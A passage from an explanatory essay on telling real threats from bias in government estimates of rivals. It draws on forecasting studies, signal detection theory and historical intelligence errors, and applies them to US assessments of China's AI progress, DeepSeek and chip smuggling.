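Evidence that lowered the chance of cheating from 60 percent to 40 would persuade the first minister. The other two would need the chance to fall below 4.8 percent. Evidence that countries can recover from being a few months behind might persuade the third. A critic who knew only that all three had voted no couldn't tell which argument to try, or whether any of them was biased.

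Small disagreements about harm can also look like large disagreements about China. If one official considers a missed threat as bad as a false alarm and another considers it twice as bad, the first would act when the probability of a threat reaches 50 percent and the second when it reaches 33 percent. If they instead consider a missed threat 20 and 21 times as bad, their thresholds are almost the same, at 4.8 and 4.5 percent.

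### Changing the costs but not the evidence

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested whether people would lean toward an unlikely answer when one kind of mistake had worse consequences than the other. The experiment involved 670 people at a University of Zurich laboratory. A monitor rolled a die out of the players' sight. The correct color was red if the die showed 1 or 2, and blue otherwise. Each player then received a private hint that was right 60 percent of the time and guessed the color.

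In some sessions, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong guess lost 3. In others, the stakes doubled to 6 francs whenever the state was red. A player who missed red then ended up 12 francs worse off than one who caught it, compared with 6 francs for a mistake about blue. Red was therefore like a threat that is unlikely but damaging to miss.

The players had the same evidence in both versions, so rational players would have had the same beliefs. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives these beliefs for someone who has only their own hint. The best guesses are those that maximize average winnings:

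| Private hint | Chance that the state is red | Best guess if both mistakes cost the same | Best guess if missing red costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 43% | Blue | Red |
| **Blue** | 25% | Blue | Blue |

When both mistakes are equally bad, nobody in this position should guess red, because blue is still more likely even after a red hint. If wrongly guessing blue is the worse mistake, the probability needed to justify guessing red drops to 33 percent, and anyone with a red hint should guess red.

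Players guessed red 16.9 percent of the time when the costs were equal and 58.8 percent when they were unequal. A fairly small difference in costs thus more than tripled the number of alarms, even though red was no more likely.

The calculation predicts about 0 and 47 percent for players who see only their own hints, so it doesn't explain every guess. The experiment recorded players' guesses but not how likely they thought red was, so higher stakes might have inflated some players' estimates as well as lowering their thresholds. That would be the same double counting as when an analyst rounds up a danger "to be safe".

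Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a bias. Some psychologists think people evolved to see hidden agents behind chance events because overlooking an enemy used to be so dangerous. In half of the treatments, the instructions described the results of the red state as rewards and punishments ("We will punish you") instead of changes in income. This wording didn't change the payoffs, so extra red guesses would have been a sign of bias. The researchers detected no effect, but they acknowledge that the wording may have been too weak. Their experiment shows that unequal costs can produce a strong lean without this bias, but it doesn't explain why real hawks lean the way they do.

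Half of the treatments also let players see earlier guesses. This made little difference when the costs were equal, since most players guessed blue anyway. When the costs were unequal, red and blue were equally attractive before any hints arrived, and groups tended to follow their early guessers, some toward red and others toward blue. Similarly, if the arguments about an agreement are closely balanced, the first few people to speak in a ministry may decide whether it takes a hard line, and an outsider might mistake the result for a shared bias.

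The paper's mathematical model suggests that moderate biases are hard to detect in people who keep learning. Suppose an observer believes that reports about a rival are 90 percent reliable, so a harmless rival should look hostile in 10 percent of them. If bias raises that share to 20 percent, the observer will usually still become less suspicious as reports come in, only more slowly. But if the observer believes that reports are only 60 percent reliable, and bias raises the share that look hostile from 40 to 60 percent, the observer will grow more and more suspicious of a harmless rival. Evidence about a government's AI plans is often ambiguous, so the second case is a real danger.

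The researchers chose the costs and probabilities in the laboratory, but people dispute both in AI policy, so there is no agreed right answer to compare an official's choice with.

### Comparing forecasts with events

Researchers can also ask officials for probabilities and see how often they are right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected 63,130 such judgments from 1,894 officials studying at four defense schools, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and nearly three-quarters were military officers. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

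The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if it was false), so lower scores are better. An official who said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, but the average official scored 0.28.

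Overconfidence can make officials too hawkish or not hawkish enough. By these figures, an official who puts the chance of Chinese cheating at 90 percent is probably too alarmed, while one who puts it at 10 percent is probably not alarmed enough.

Friedman found that officials erred toward accepting whatever statement a question contained. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair of questions should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 pairs the sum averaged 110 percent. Friedman calls this a bias toward false positives and thinks it may contribute to exaggerated threats.

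Estimates would tilt hawkish if officials overestimate whatever possibility they are asked about and agencies mostly ask whether a threat exists. The answer to "Is China training a secret model?" would then be too high, but so would the answer to "Is China keeping the agreement?" Researchers can test for this error by checking whether the probabilities of cheating and compliance add up to more than 100 percent. But a consistent suspicion of China would pass this test. If the true chance of cheating is 10 percent, biased officials could put cheating at 30 percent and compliance at 70 percent, and their answers would still add up to 100.

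Professional analysts have shown the opposite problem, underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Of these, 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent, and the stated probabilities were fairly close to how often the events happened. Where the two differed, it was mainly because likely events happened more often than the analysts predicted and unlikely ones less often. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", also found good accuracy and underconfidence.

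Friedman's officials answered a survey quickly, while the Canadian analysts wrote reports that their managers reviewed. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to defend their forecasts made the analysts cautious, since the analysts were more underconfident on harder and more important questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that comparing these analysts with other forecasters might be unfair.

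A government still needs to know which kind of forecaster it has. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula could remove most of the Canadians' underconfidence. If f is the original forecast,

corrected forecast = f^2.2 / (f^2.2 + (1 − f)^2.2)

This turns 10 percent into about 1 percent, and 25 percent into about 8 percent. When Friedman's officials said 10 percent, the right figure was 32 percent. So if a government's threshold for acting is 4.8 percent, a 10 percent estimate could justify refusing an agreement if it came from one group and signing it if it came from the other.

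Applying either correction to Chinese cheating on an AI agreement would be rash. Friedman advises officials to treat unlikely outcomes as having a probability closer to 40 percent than to 10. That advice suits a survey in which many of the statements are true, but a government that applied it to every remote danger would take a hard line against almost everyone.

Friedman found that two minutes of reading about earlier officials' mistakes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), mainly by making people less certain. But *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* cautions that indiscriminate warnings about overconfidence may replace it with underconfidence. An analyst who responded by raising the estimated chance of cheating from 2 percent to 10 percent would make a government with a low threshold for acting more hawkish.

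### Whether the errors lean toward hostility

Neither Friedman nor Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts of hostile acts with forecasts of friendly ones. The average Canadian forecast was within one percentage point of how often the events happened, which might seem to rule out a tilt. But an average can hide one, as these invented figures show:

| Events | Number of forecasts | Average forecast | How often they happened |
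|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile acts by a rival** | 100 | 40% | 20% |
| **Friendly acts by a rival** | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| **All events** | 200 | 35% | 35% |

Researchers looking for a hawkish tilt have to sort events into hostile and friendly before they compare forecasts with outcomes. They also need forecasts about other countries, because analysts who expect too much aggression from everyone are not biased against a rival in particular.

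Miller (2021) comes closer to such a test in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which examines close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Its online appendix compares the errors for adversaries, allies and other countries, allowing for differences such as type of government. Missed threats were about 25 percentage points less common for adversaries than for countries that were neither adversaries nor allies. False alarms were about 9 points more common, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 points fewer to 31 points more. False alarms were also about 9 points more common for allies, which hostility toward a rival can't explain. The study therefore doesn't show a bias against adversaries, but it is too small to rule out a substantial one.

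AI policy offers even fewer cases. Suppose an agency gives ten separate warnings about a rival, each putting the chance of cheating at 10 percent, and the rival never cheats. A perfectly calibrated agency would see this result 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), though it may look alarmist. With about 30 such warnings, the chance of seeing no cheating would fall to about 4 percent, making luck an unlikely explanation.

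### Skill at spotting threats and readiness to raise the alarm

Signal detection theory separates an analyst's ability to tell threats from harmless cases from their readiness to raise the alarm. McClelland's *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (2011) recommends the theory for evaluating intelligence analysis. According to a National Academies summary, McClelland's examples come from technology, medicine and science policy, where people also have to act on uncertain evidence.

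Suppose two analysts review reports about foreign data centers. The first raises the alarm for 90 percent of real threats and 40 percent of harmless projects, and the second for 78 percent of real threats and 22 percent of harmless projects. They are equally good at telling threats from harmless projects, although the first looks better to anyone who counts only missed threats and the second to anyone who counts only false alarms.

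Suppose an analyst scores each report by how threatening it looks and raises the alarm whenever the score passes a cutoff. The scores for threats and for harmless projects each follow a bell curve, but threats have a higher average. The analyst's skill, written d′, is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

A hit rate of 90 percent puts the first analyst's cutoff 1.28 standard deviations below the average threat. A false alarm rate of 40 percent puts the same cutoff 0.25 above the average harmless project. The distances for the second analyst are both 0.77:

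first analyst: d′ = 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53

second analyst: d′ = 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54

Which cutoff is better depends on how common threats are and how much harm each mistake does. The best policy is to raise the alarm when the evidence is at least k times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless project, where

k = (number of harmless projects / number of threats) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss)

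If 10 percent of the projects are threats and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, k is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. The first analyst's cutoff almost exactly matches this value. At that cutoff, the bell curve for threats has a height of 0.175 and the curve for harmless projects has a height of 0.386, a ratio of about 0.45. The second analyst's cutoff corresponds to a k of 1, which is a little too high.

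If a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, k is 9 × 1/2, or 4.5, and both analysts raise far too many alarms. An equally skilled analyst using the best cutoff for this case would catch about 42 percent of the threats and raise false alarms for 4 percent of the harmless projects. The table gives the results for 1,000 projects, including 100 threats, and counts each false alarm as 1 unit of harm.

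| | Missed threats | False alarms | Total harm if a miss is 20 times as bad | Total harm if a miss is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First analyst** | 10 | 360 | 560 | 380 |
| **Second analyst** | 22 | 198 | 638 | 242 |
| **Analyst with the higher cutoff** | 58 | 36 | 1,196 | 152 |
| **Nobody raises an alarm** | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |

Four out of five of the first analyst's alarms are false. That much suspicion is still right if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but if a miss is only twice as bad, the analyst does almost twice as much harm as raising no alarms at all would.

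The first analyst in effect raises the alarm whenever the chance of a threat exceeds 4.8 percent, the same threshold as in the insurance argument. A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of bias unless critics can also show that the gap between the harm of a missed threat and the harm of a false alarm is smaller than hawks believe.

The method doesn't fully separate beliefs from caution, either. An analyst who wrongly thought half the projects were threats, and considered a miss 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, would use the same cutoff as the first analyst (1 × 1/2.2 is also about 0.45). To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask both analysts for their probabilities. They would also need to find out which projects really were threats, and a rival that hid an AI program would keep its data centers out of the count.

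### Experiments that change one thing at a time

The study of the Israeli peace plan changed only the plan's supposed author, so it could not distinguish bias from a reasonable fear of hidden loopholes. A stricter experiment would remove that fear.

Suppose officials see a 30 percent chance of a hidden loophole in a Chinese draft and a 10 percent chance in an identical draft from a neutral country. Independent lawyers who catch 95 percent of loopholes and never report one that isn't there then examine both drafts and find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chances should fall to about 2.1 percent and 0.6 percent, shrinking the gap from 20 points to less than 2. If the officials still thought much worse of the Chinese draft, they would need some other reason, such as a belief that China would propose only terms that favored it.

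Researchers can also show two groups the same evidence. McKay and Efferson describe a study in which hidden observers watched conversations between men and women who had just met. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. Since both groups watched the same conversations, the difference suggests that at least one was biased. But their earlier experiences might have given men and women different but reasonable starting beliefs. In that case, their estimates should move closer together as they watch more conversations.

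American and Chinese analysts could take a similar test by assessing a third country's AI program from the same file. Initial disagreement would prove little, but if the two groups still disagreed after seeing a large amount of the same evidence, that would suggest at least one of them was misreading it.

A good test should also penalize bias. In another experiment that McKay and Efferson discuss, players searched for hidden fruit on a computer and predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They tended to predict streaks, although the results were as random as coin tosses. Every way of guessing earned the same on average, so players who predicted streaks lost nothing by it and may not have believed in them at all. McKay and Efferson suggest making success more likely after a failure, so that anyone who bet on streaks would lose money. Surveys about China share the experiment's flaw, because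 an official who exaggerates a threat on a questionnaire faces no penalty.

For AI policy, the most revealing experiments would vary either the evidence about a rival or the harm a mistake would do. Officials should revise their estimate of the rival when the evidence changes, but a change in the harm should normally affect only their threshold for acting.

| Test | A cautious official with accurate beliefs | An official with a tilted estimate |
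|---|---|---|
| **The rival makes a gesture that is hard to fake** | Lowers the estimate as much as the evidence warrants | Lowers it too little |
| **A needless hard line becomes more harmful** | Keeps the estimate and raises the threshold | Lowers the estimate if it was padded, and otherwise keeps it too high |
| **A neutral country makes the same proposal** | Trusts it more only as far as the countries' records justify | Trusts it much more |
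| **Researchers ask about compliance instead of cheating** | Gives two answers that add up to 100% | May also give answers that add up to 100% |
| **Many forecasts come due** | Is about as accurate on hostile acts as on friendly ones | Expects too many hostile acts and too few friendly ones |

Suppose two officials refuse the draft agreement. One sees a 10 percent chance that the rival would cheat and the other sees a 50 percent chance, but both think a missed threat would do 100 units of harm and a false alarm 5. They then learn that a false alarm would do 50 units of harm, perhaps because refusing would end other cooperation that their country values. The chance of cheating needed to justify refusal rises from 4.8 percent to 33 percent. The first official should now accept the agreement, while the second should still refuse. The second official's refusal therefore depends on a high estimate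 of the rival's hostility, but researchers would still have to find out whether that estimate is too high.

If an official lowered their estimate of the chance that a rival is cheating from 10 percent to 2 percent after hearing this news, they had probably inflated the first estimate. The test works only if the news contains no information about the rival. Reducing the harm of a missed threat would be a worse test, because the rival would then have less to gain from cheating and might really be less likely to cheat.

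### Secret evidence and warnings that change events

Friedman's questions covered military, economic and political affairs, and the Canadian forecasts were about the Middle East and Africa. Neither study shows how well officials judge China's AI program. Governments could find out by scoring their own analysts' forecasts, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track accuracy, so they don't know what biases they have.

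In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) found that many people in American intelligence opposed scoring forecasts for accuracy and preferred expert critiques of past reports. The researchers argue that experts in other complex fields who rely only on such critiques often learn the wrong lessons.

The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) describes how secrecy can prevent agencies from examining their own performance, since doing so might reveal their sources. Secrecy is an even greater problem for outsiders. If officials think China is more hostile than the public evidence suggests, they may be biased, or they may have read an intercepted message that the public hasn't seen.

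The other obstacle is that a prediction can change the event it describes. Suppose an agency warns that a rival will probably steal a leading model's weights. The developer tightens its security, and the rival gives up. The warning goes into the record as a false alarm, although it may have prevented a theft. A warning that a rival intends to race can instead help start the race, and the agency then appears to have been right.

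## How past and present estimates of rivals compare with the facts

Officials once had to guess about threats that can now be checked against opened archives, defectors' accounts or inspectors' findings. American intelligence badly overestimated some threats and badly underestimated others. An agency can go wrong because its evidence is bad, because it draws a bad inference from good evidence, or because it deliberately adds a margin of safety. These errors call for different remedies, so the cause of each matters as much as its size.

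### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and it launched the satellite Sputnik within weeks. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compare the estimate that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

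| | Actual launchers | Agencies' estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high.

A margin of safety explains some of the early alarm. Until January 1960, the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians compared that number with how many the United States planned to build, according to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates then switched to estimating what the Soviets would probably build. But every estimate in the table dates from after the switch, so most of the error must have had another cause.

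According to Parkinson and Potter, analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force because they inferred from continued tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, that the Soviets would deploy it in large numbers. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller one. The CIA had not yet identified a single deployed launch site and relied partly on Soviet boasts instead. In June 1959, its analysts accepted as fact Premier Nikita Khrushchev's claim that mass production had begun. According to Thielmann, Khrushchev told his son that the important thing was "that Americans believed in our power".

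Better intelligence corrected the mistake. In early September 1961, the agencies' separate estimates of Soviet launchers still ran from "a few" to 125, according to a memo published by the Office of the Historian at the State Department. Later that month they agreed on 10 to 25 and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, according to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the Office of the Historian. The actual figure, 91, fell within the forecast range. Air Force intelligence took part in the estimate but dissented, putting the number at about 50 in mid-1961 and forecasting about 250 by mid-1963.

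This comes close to the test in which two groups judge a rival from the same file, and the Air Force was the group that misread it. It also stood to gain from a bigger Soviet threat, although Thielmann doubts that anyone can be sure of its motives. The agencies as a whole had not inflated every estimate, since the new evidence supported their earlier figure of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of Europe.

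### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They thought it probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team searched the country and found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. The team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991.

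Some of the evidence was false. An informant code-named Curveball had invented the mobile germ laboratories he described to German intelligence. The analysts' reasoning was at least as bad. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so they assumed it had something to hide. When they found little sign of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi skill at deception instead of counting it as evidence against their assumption.

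An earlier failure also pushed the analysts of 2002 toward alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than the agencies believed, and the analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again. When analysts raise an estimate to correct for an earlier mistake, they add a margin of safety, even if they don't intend to.

### Two Soviet surprises

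The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA had estimated that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated those estimates in a memorandum of September 20, three weeks after the test. The most probable date was almost four years too late, and the earliest was off by most of a year.

Analysts had little evidence about Soviet nuclear plants, and they expected a shortage of uranium ore to slow the bomb program. They also did not know how much the Soviets had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given them the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy. Theft could likewise cause forecasters to underestimate Chinese progress in AI.

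The Soviet biological weapons program was a missed threat of the kind hawks fear most, in which a rival signs an agreement and secretly breaks it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and expanded its weapons work. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a violation, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The scale of the program became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

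The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so evidence about Soviet germ weapons was scarce. Analysts also reasoned from their own country's experience. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and analysts could easily assume that the Soviets would reach the same conclusion.

The Soviet Union's cheating is the best historical support for distrusting an AI limit that nobody can check. It also suggests that the harm of being cheated depends on the weapon. Nearly two decades of successful cheating gave the Soviet Union nothing close to a decisive advantage, since its enemies still had nuclear weapons. A hawk has to argue that AI developed in secret would give a rival such an advantage.

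### Why the famous cases prove little

This list has two overestimates and two underestimates, but a different choice of cases could have leaned either way. People remember estimates that led to a panic, a war or a scandal, while accurate ones rarely prompt an inquiry. One estimate that may prove accurate is the Pentagon's projection, repeated for several years, that China will have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. China had a little over 600 in 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* now finds the projection increasingly plausible.

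Errors also differ in how likely they are to come to light. Suppose an agency judging its rivals' intentions misses 20 threats and raises 20 false alarms. If 90 percent of the missed threats eventually surface but only 30 percent of the false alarms do, historians will find 18 missed threats and 6 false alarms. The agency will look far too trusting, although it erred equally often in each direction. Estimates of weapons can be distorted the opposite way. Satellite photographs of Soviet launchers could expose an overestimate, but a secret laboratory that an agency missed stays hidden until somebody talks.

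Whether American officials look alarmist or complacent about Soviet missiles also depends on the period studied. They overestimated Soviet ICBMs at the start of the 1960s, then spent much of the decade underestimating how many the Soviets would build, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974.

A false alarm can look justified afterwards because the precaution seems to have worked. The United States built about a thousand ICBMs in the 1960s, and the Soviet Union never attacked. A supporter of the build-up can credit it with keeping the peace, although the Soviet Union had only four launchers in 1961 and was in no position to strike first. The later Soviet build-up is just as ambiguous. The Air Force may have been right about Soviet ambitions and wrong only about the timing, or the American missiles may have provoked the Soviet ones.

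A wrong estimate can still lead to a sound decision. Many of the scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against an all-out effort, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The article calls this a mistaken race but says the scientists were "surely right" to begin it, given what they knew in 1942. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified the work.

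By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project went on anyway, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it. This weakens the insurance argument, because a government can learn that its alarm was false and still keep the program it started in response. A needless hard line is therefore harder to reverse than its defenders assume.

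### A call for a new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

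The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence and found none. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he points out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend racing to build it. He also lists technical errors in the report, which calls OpenAI a model, refers to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task.

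The blunders suggest that few people who understood AI had checked the draft, but they are not evidence about China. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. The report did say that the two countries were "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by technology (The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the passage). Even if that was accurate, a country can match its rival's capability without trying to build AGI.

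Lovely's evidence that China was not racing is suggestive at best. He cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the industry. By his conversion that is about $190 billion, less than a market forecast of $224 billion for the United States in the same year, so he reads the plan as ordinary industrial policy. But the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders wanted by late 2024. Lovely does not claim that China was definitely not racing. He rightly argues that a commission asking for a wartime effort should have shown that it was.

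The commission could have used the insurance argument instead, admitting that a Chinese race was uncertain but arguing that the danger justified acting anyway. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later came close to this argument. In May 2025, after DeepSeek had surprised Washington, he said that China was doing better than Americans thought, and added, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He said Americans should assume this "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025).

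Tests of Chinese models can confirm or refute the estimate in Kuiken's first remark. The second remark adds a permanent margin of safety. It resembles the reasoning about Iraq because no Chinese model, however weak, could be evidence against it. Chinese companies may well hold back their strongest systems, but American companies do too, so the assumption would not by itself narrow the gap.

### What China is trying to build

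Most descriptions of China's AI policy in 2026 emphasize using AI over racing to a single finish line. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete along other lines partly because of the limits they face and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. In Rapley's account, Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, but does not intend to slow down just because Americans fear losing control of their own systems.

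The USCC, the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, has published similar work. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by one of its research groups, describes how Chinese factories that use open AI models produce industrial data that can improve the models. It warns that China could gain an advantage this way even if chip controls worked perfectly. The warning is still hawkish, but it concerns a different kind of contest from the one Helberg described, and a crash program to build AGI would do little to counter this advantage.

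Some Chinese companies also show clear signs of ambition at the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said before the company became famous that its goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a plan for reaching superintelligence, and the company had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The companies making these statements also want to attract staff and investors.

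A government project is the wrong thing to look for when judging whether China is racing, though people who doubt that it is often point out that it has no Manhattan Project. Private companies lead the American effort as well, and Chinese companies could race without orders from Beijing, as long as Beijing did not stop them. Lovely's article does contain good evidence that no such project was visible in 2024. It reproduces a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relays the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from Shanghai and Beijing that year. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, yet he found officials and investors uninterested in an arms race and content to copy whatever the Americans achieved.

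Ambition to build AGI does not establish hostile intent. A company may want to build AGI only to sell it, and a government that lets it try may want the technology for factories and hospitals. None of the evidence for Chinese ambition shows a plan to dominate other countries with AI, though a government with such a plan would be unlikely to publish it.

### DeepSeek and the models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones while apparently using far less computing power. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the two countries talked about the model. American officials took it as proof that chips were leaking through the export controls, while Chinese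 state media took it as proof that the controls had failed. Chinese engineers noticed that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

The shock is evidence of an underestimate, since investors who had expected R1 would not have sold so many shares in one day. Many of them, and many officials, had assumed that a country with weaker chips would stay well behind. Hsu's contacts had talked of catching up with the Americans a few years after any breakthrough, but Chinese companies were soon doing so within months. The Bulletin article, which warned against panic several years before R1, also looks too relaxed now. It dismissed talk of an "AI gap" by pointing to the West's hold over chips, research and talent.

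The gap between the best American and Chinese models had been closing before most people noticed. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on a popular test of general knowledge at the end of 2023, and by 0.3 points a year later. These figures exaggerate the change, because models were approaching the top score and had little room to pull ahead. But estimates for 2026 still put China only three to eight months behind.

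Hawks can fairly claim that they took Chinese developers more seriously than their critics did, but they judged the implications less well. Chinese engineers built R1 with H800s, weakened chips Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls, so anyone who had expected those controls to keep China far behind had also underestimated it. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they thought efficient models would reduce demand for chips were wrong too, since the American and Chinese governments both kept backing ever larger data centers.

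### The smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is the clearest case in which a forecast suspicious of China came true. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described smuggling as limited but likely to grow if China-linked buyers organized it. In late 2023, the Center for a New American Security also found low volumes and expected them to grow.

By 2025 the same think tank put its median estimate at around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. That would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

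Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists reported missing on their way to legitimate buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, it estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The two results support each other, but both depend on guesses about activity nobody has observed, and the 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

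Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Mismatched records can also have innocent causes.

Nvidia denied for years that its best chips were reaching China this way. Megaspeed, the company at the center of the scandal, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks accounted for only about 86,000, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of commenting publicly on their investigation of Megaspeed. On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were moving computers built with Nvidia chips.

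Huang also testified that he had learned of the investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Commercial interest worked against the hawkish view in this case, because Nvidia had the most to lose from tighter controls and was also the company assuring officials that the existing ones were working.

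The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that there "will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chip smuggling shows that Chinese buyers badly want American chips, as they would in any growing industry, but it doesn't show that there is a race that one side will win. It also doesn't show that China breaks its promises, because the smugglers were breaking American law, and selling the chips is legal inside China.

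The smuggling estimate matters for the draft agreement, which depends on inspectors finding the chips. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time. If the estimate is right, enough computing power to supply a leading AI company reached China while American officials were trying to stop it. Inspectors inside China would have better access than customs officers abroad, but they would also be looking for chips whose owners are used to hiding them.

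### Which way estimates of China's AI have erred

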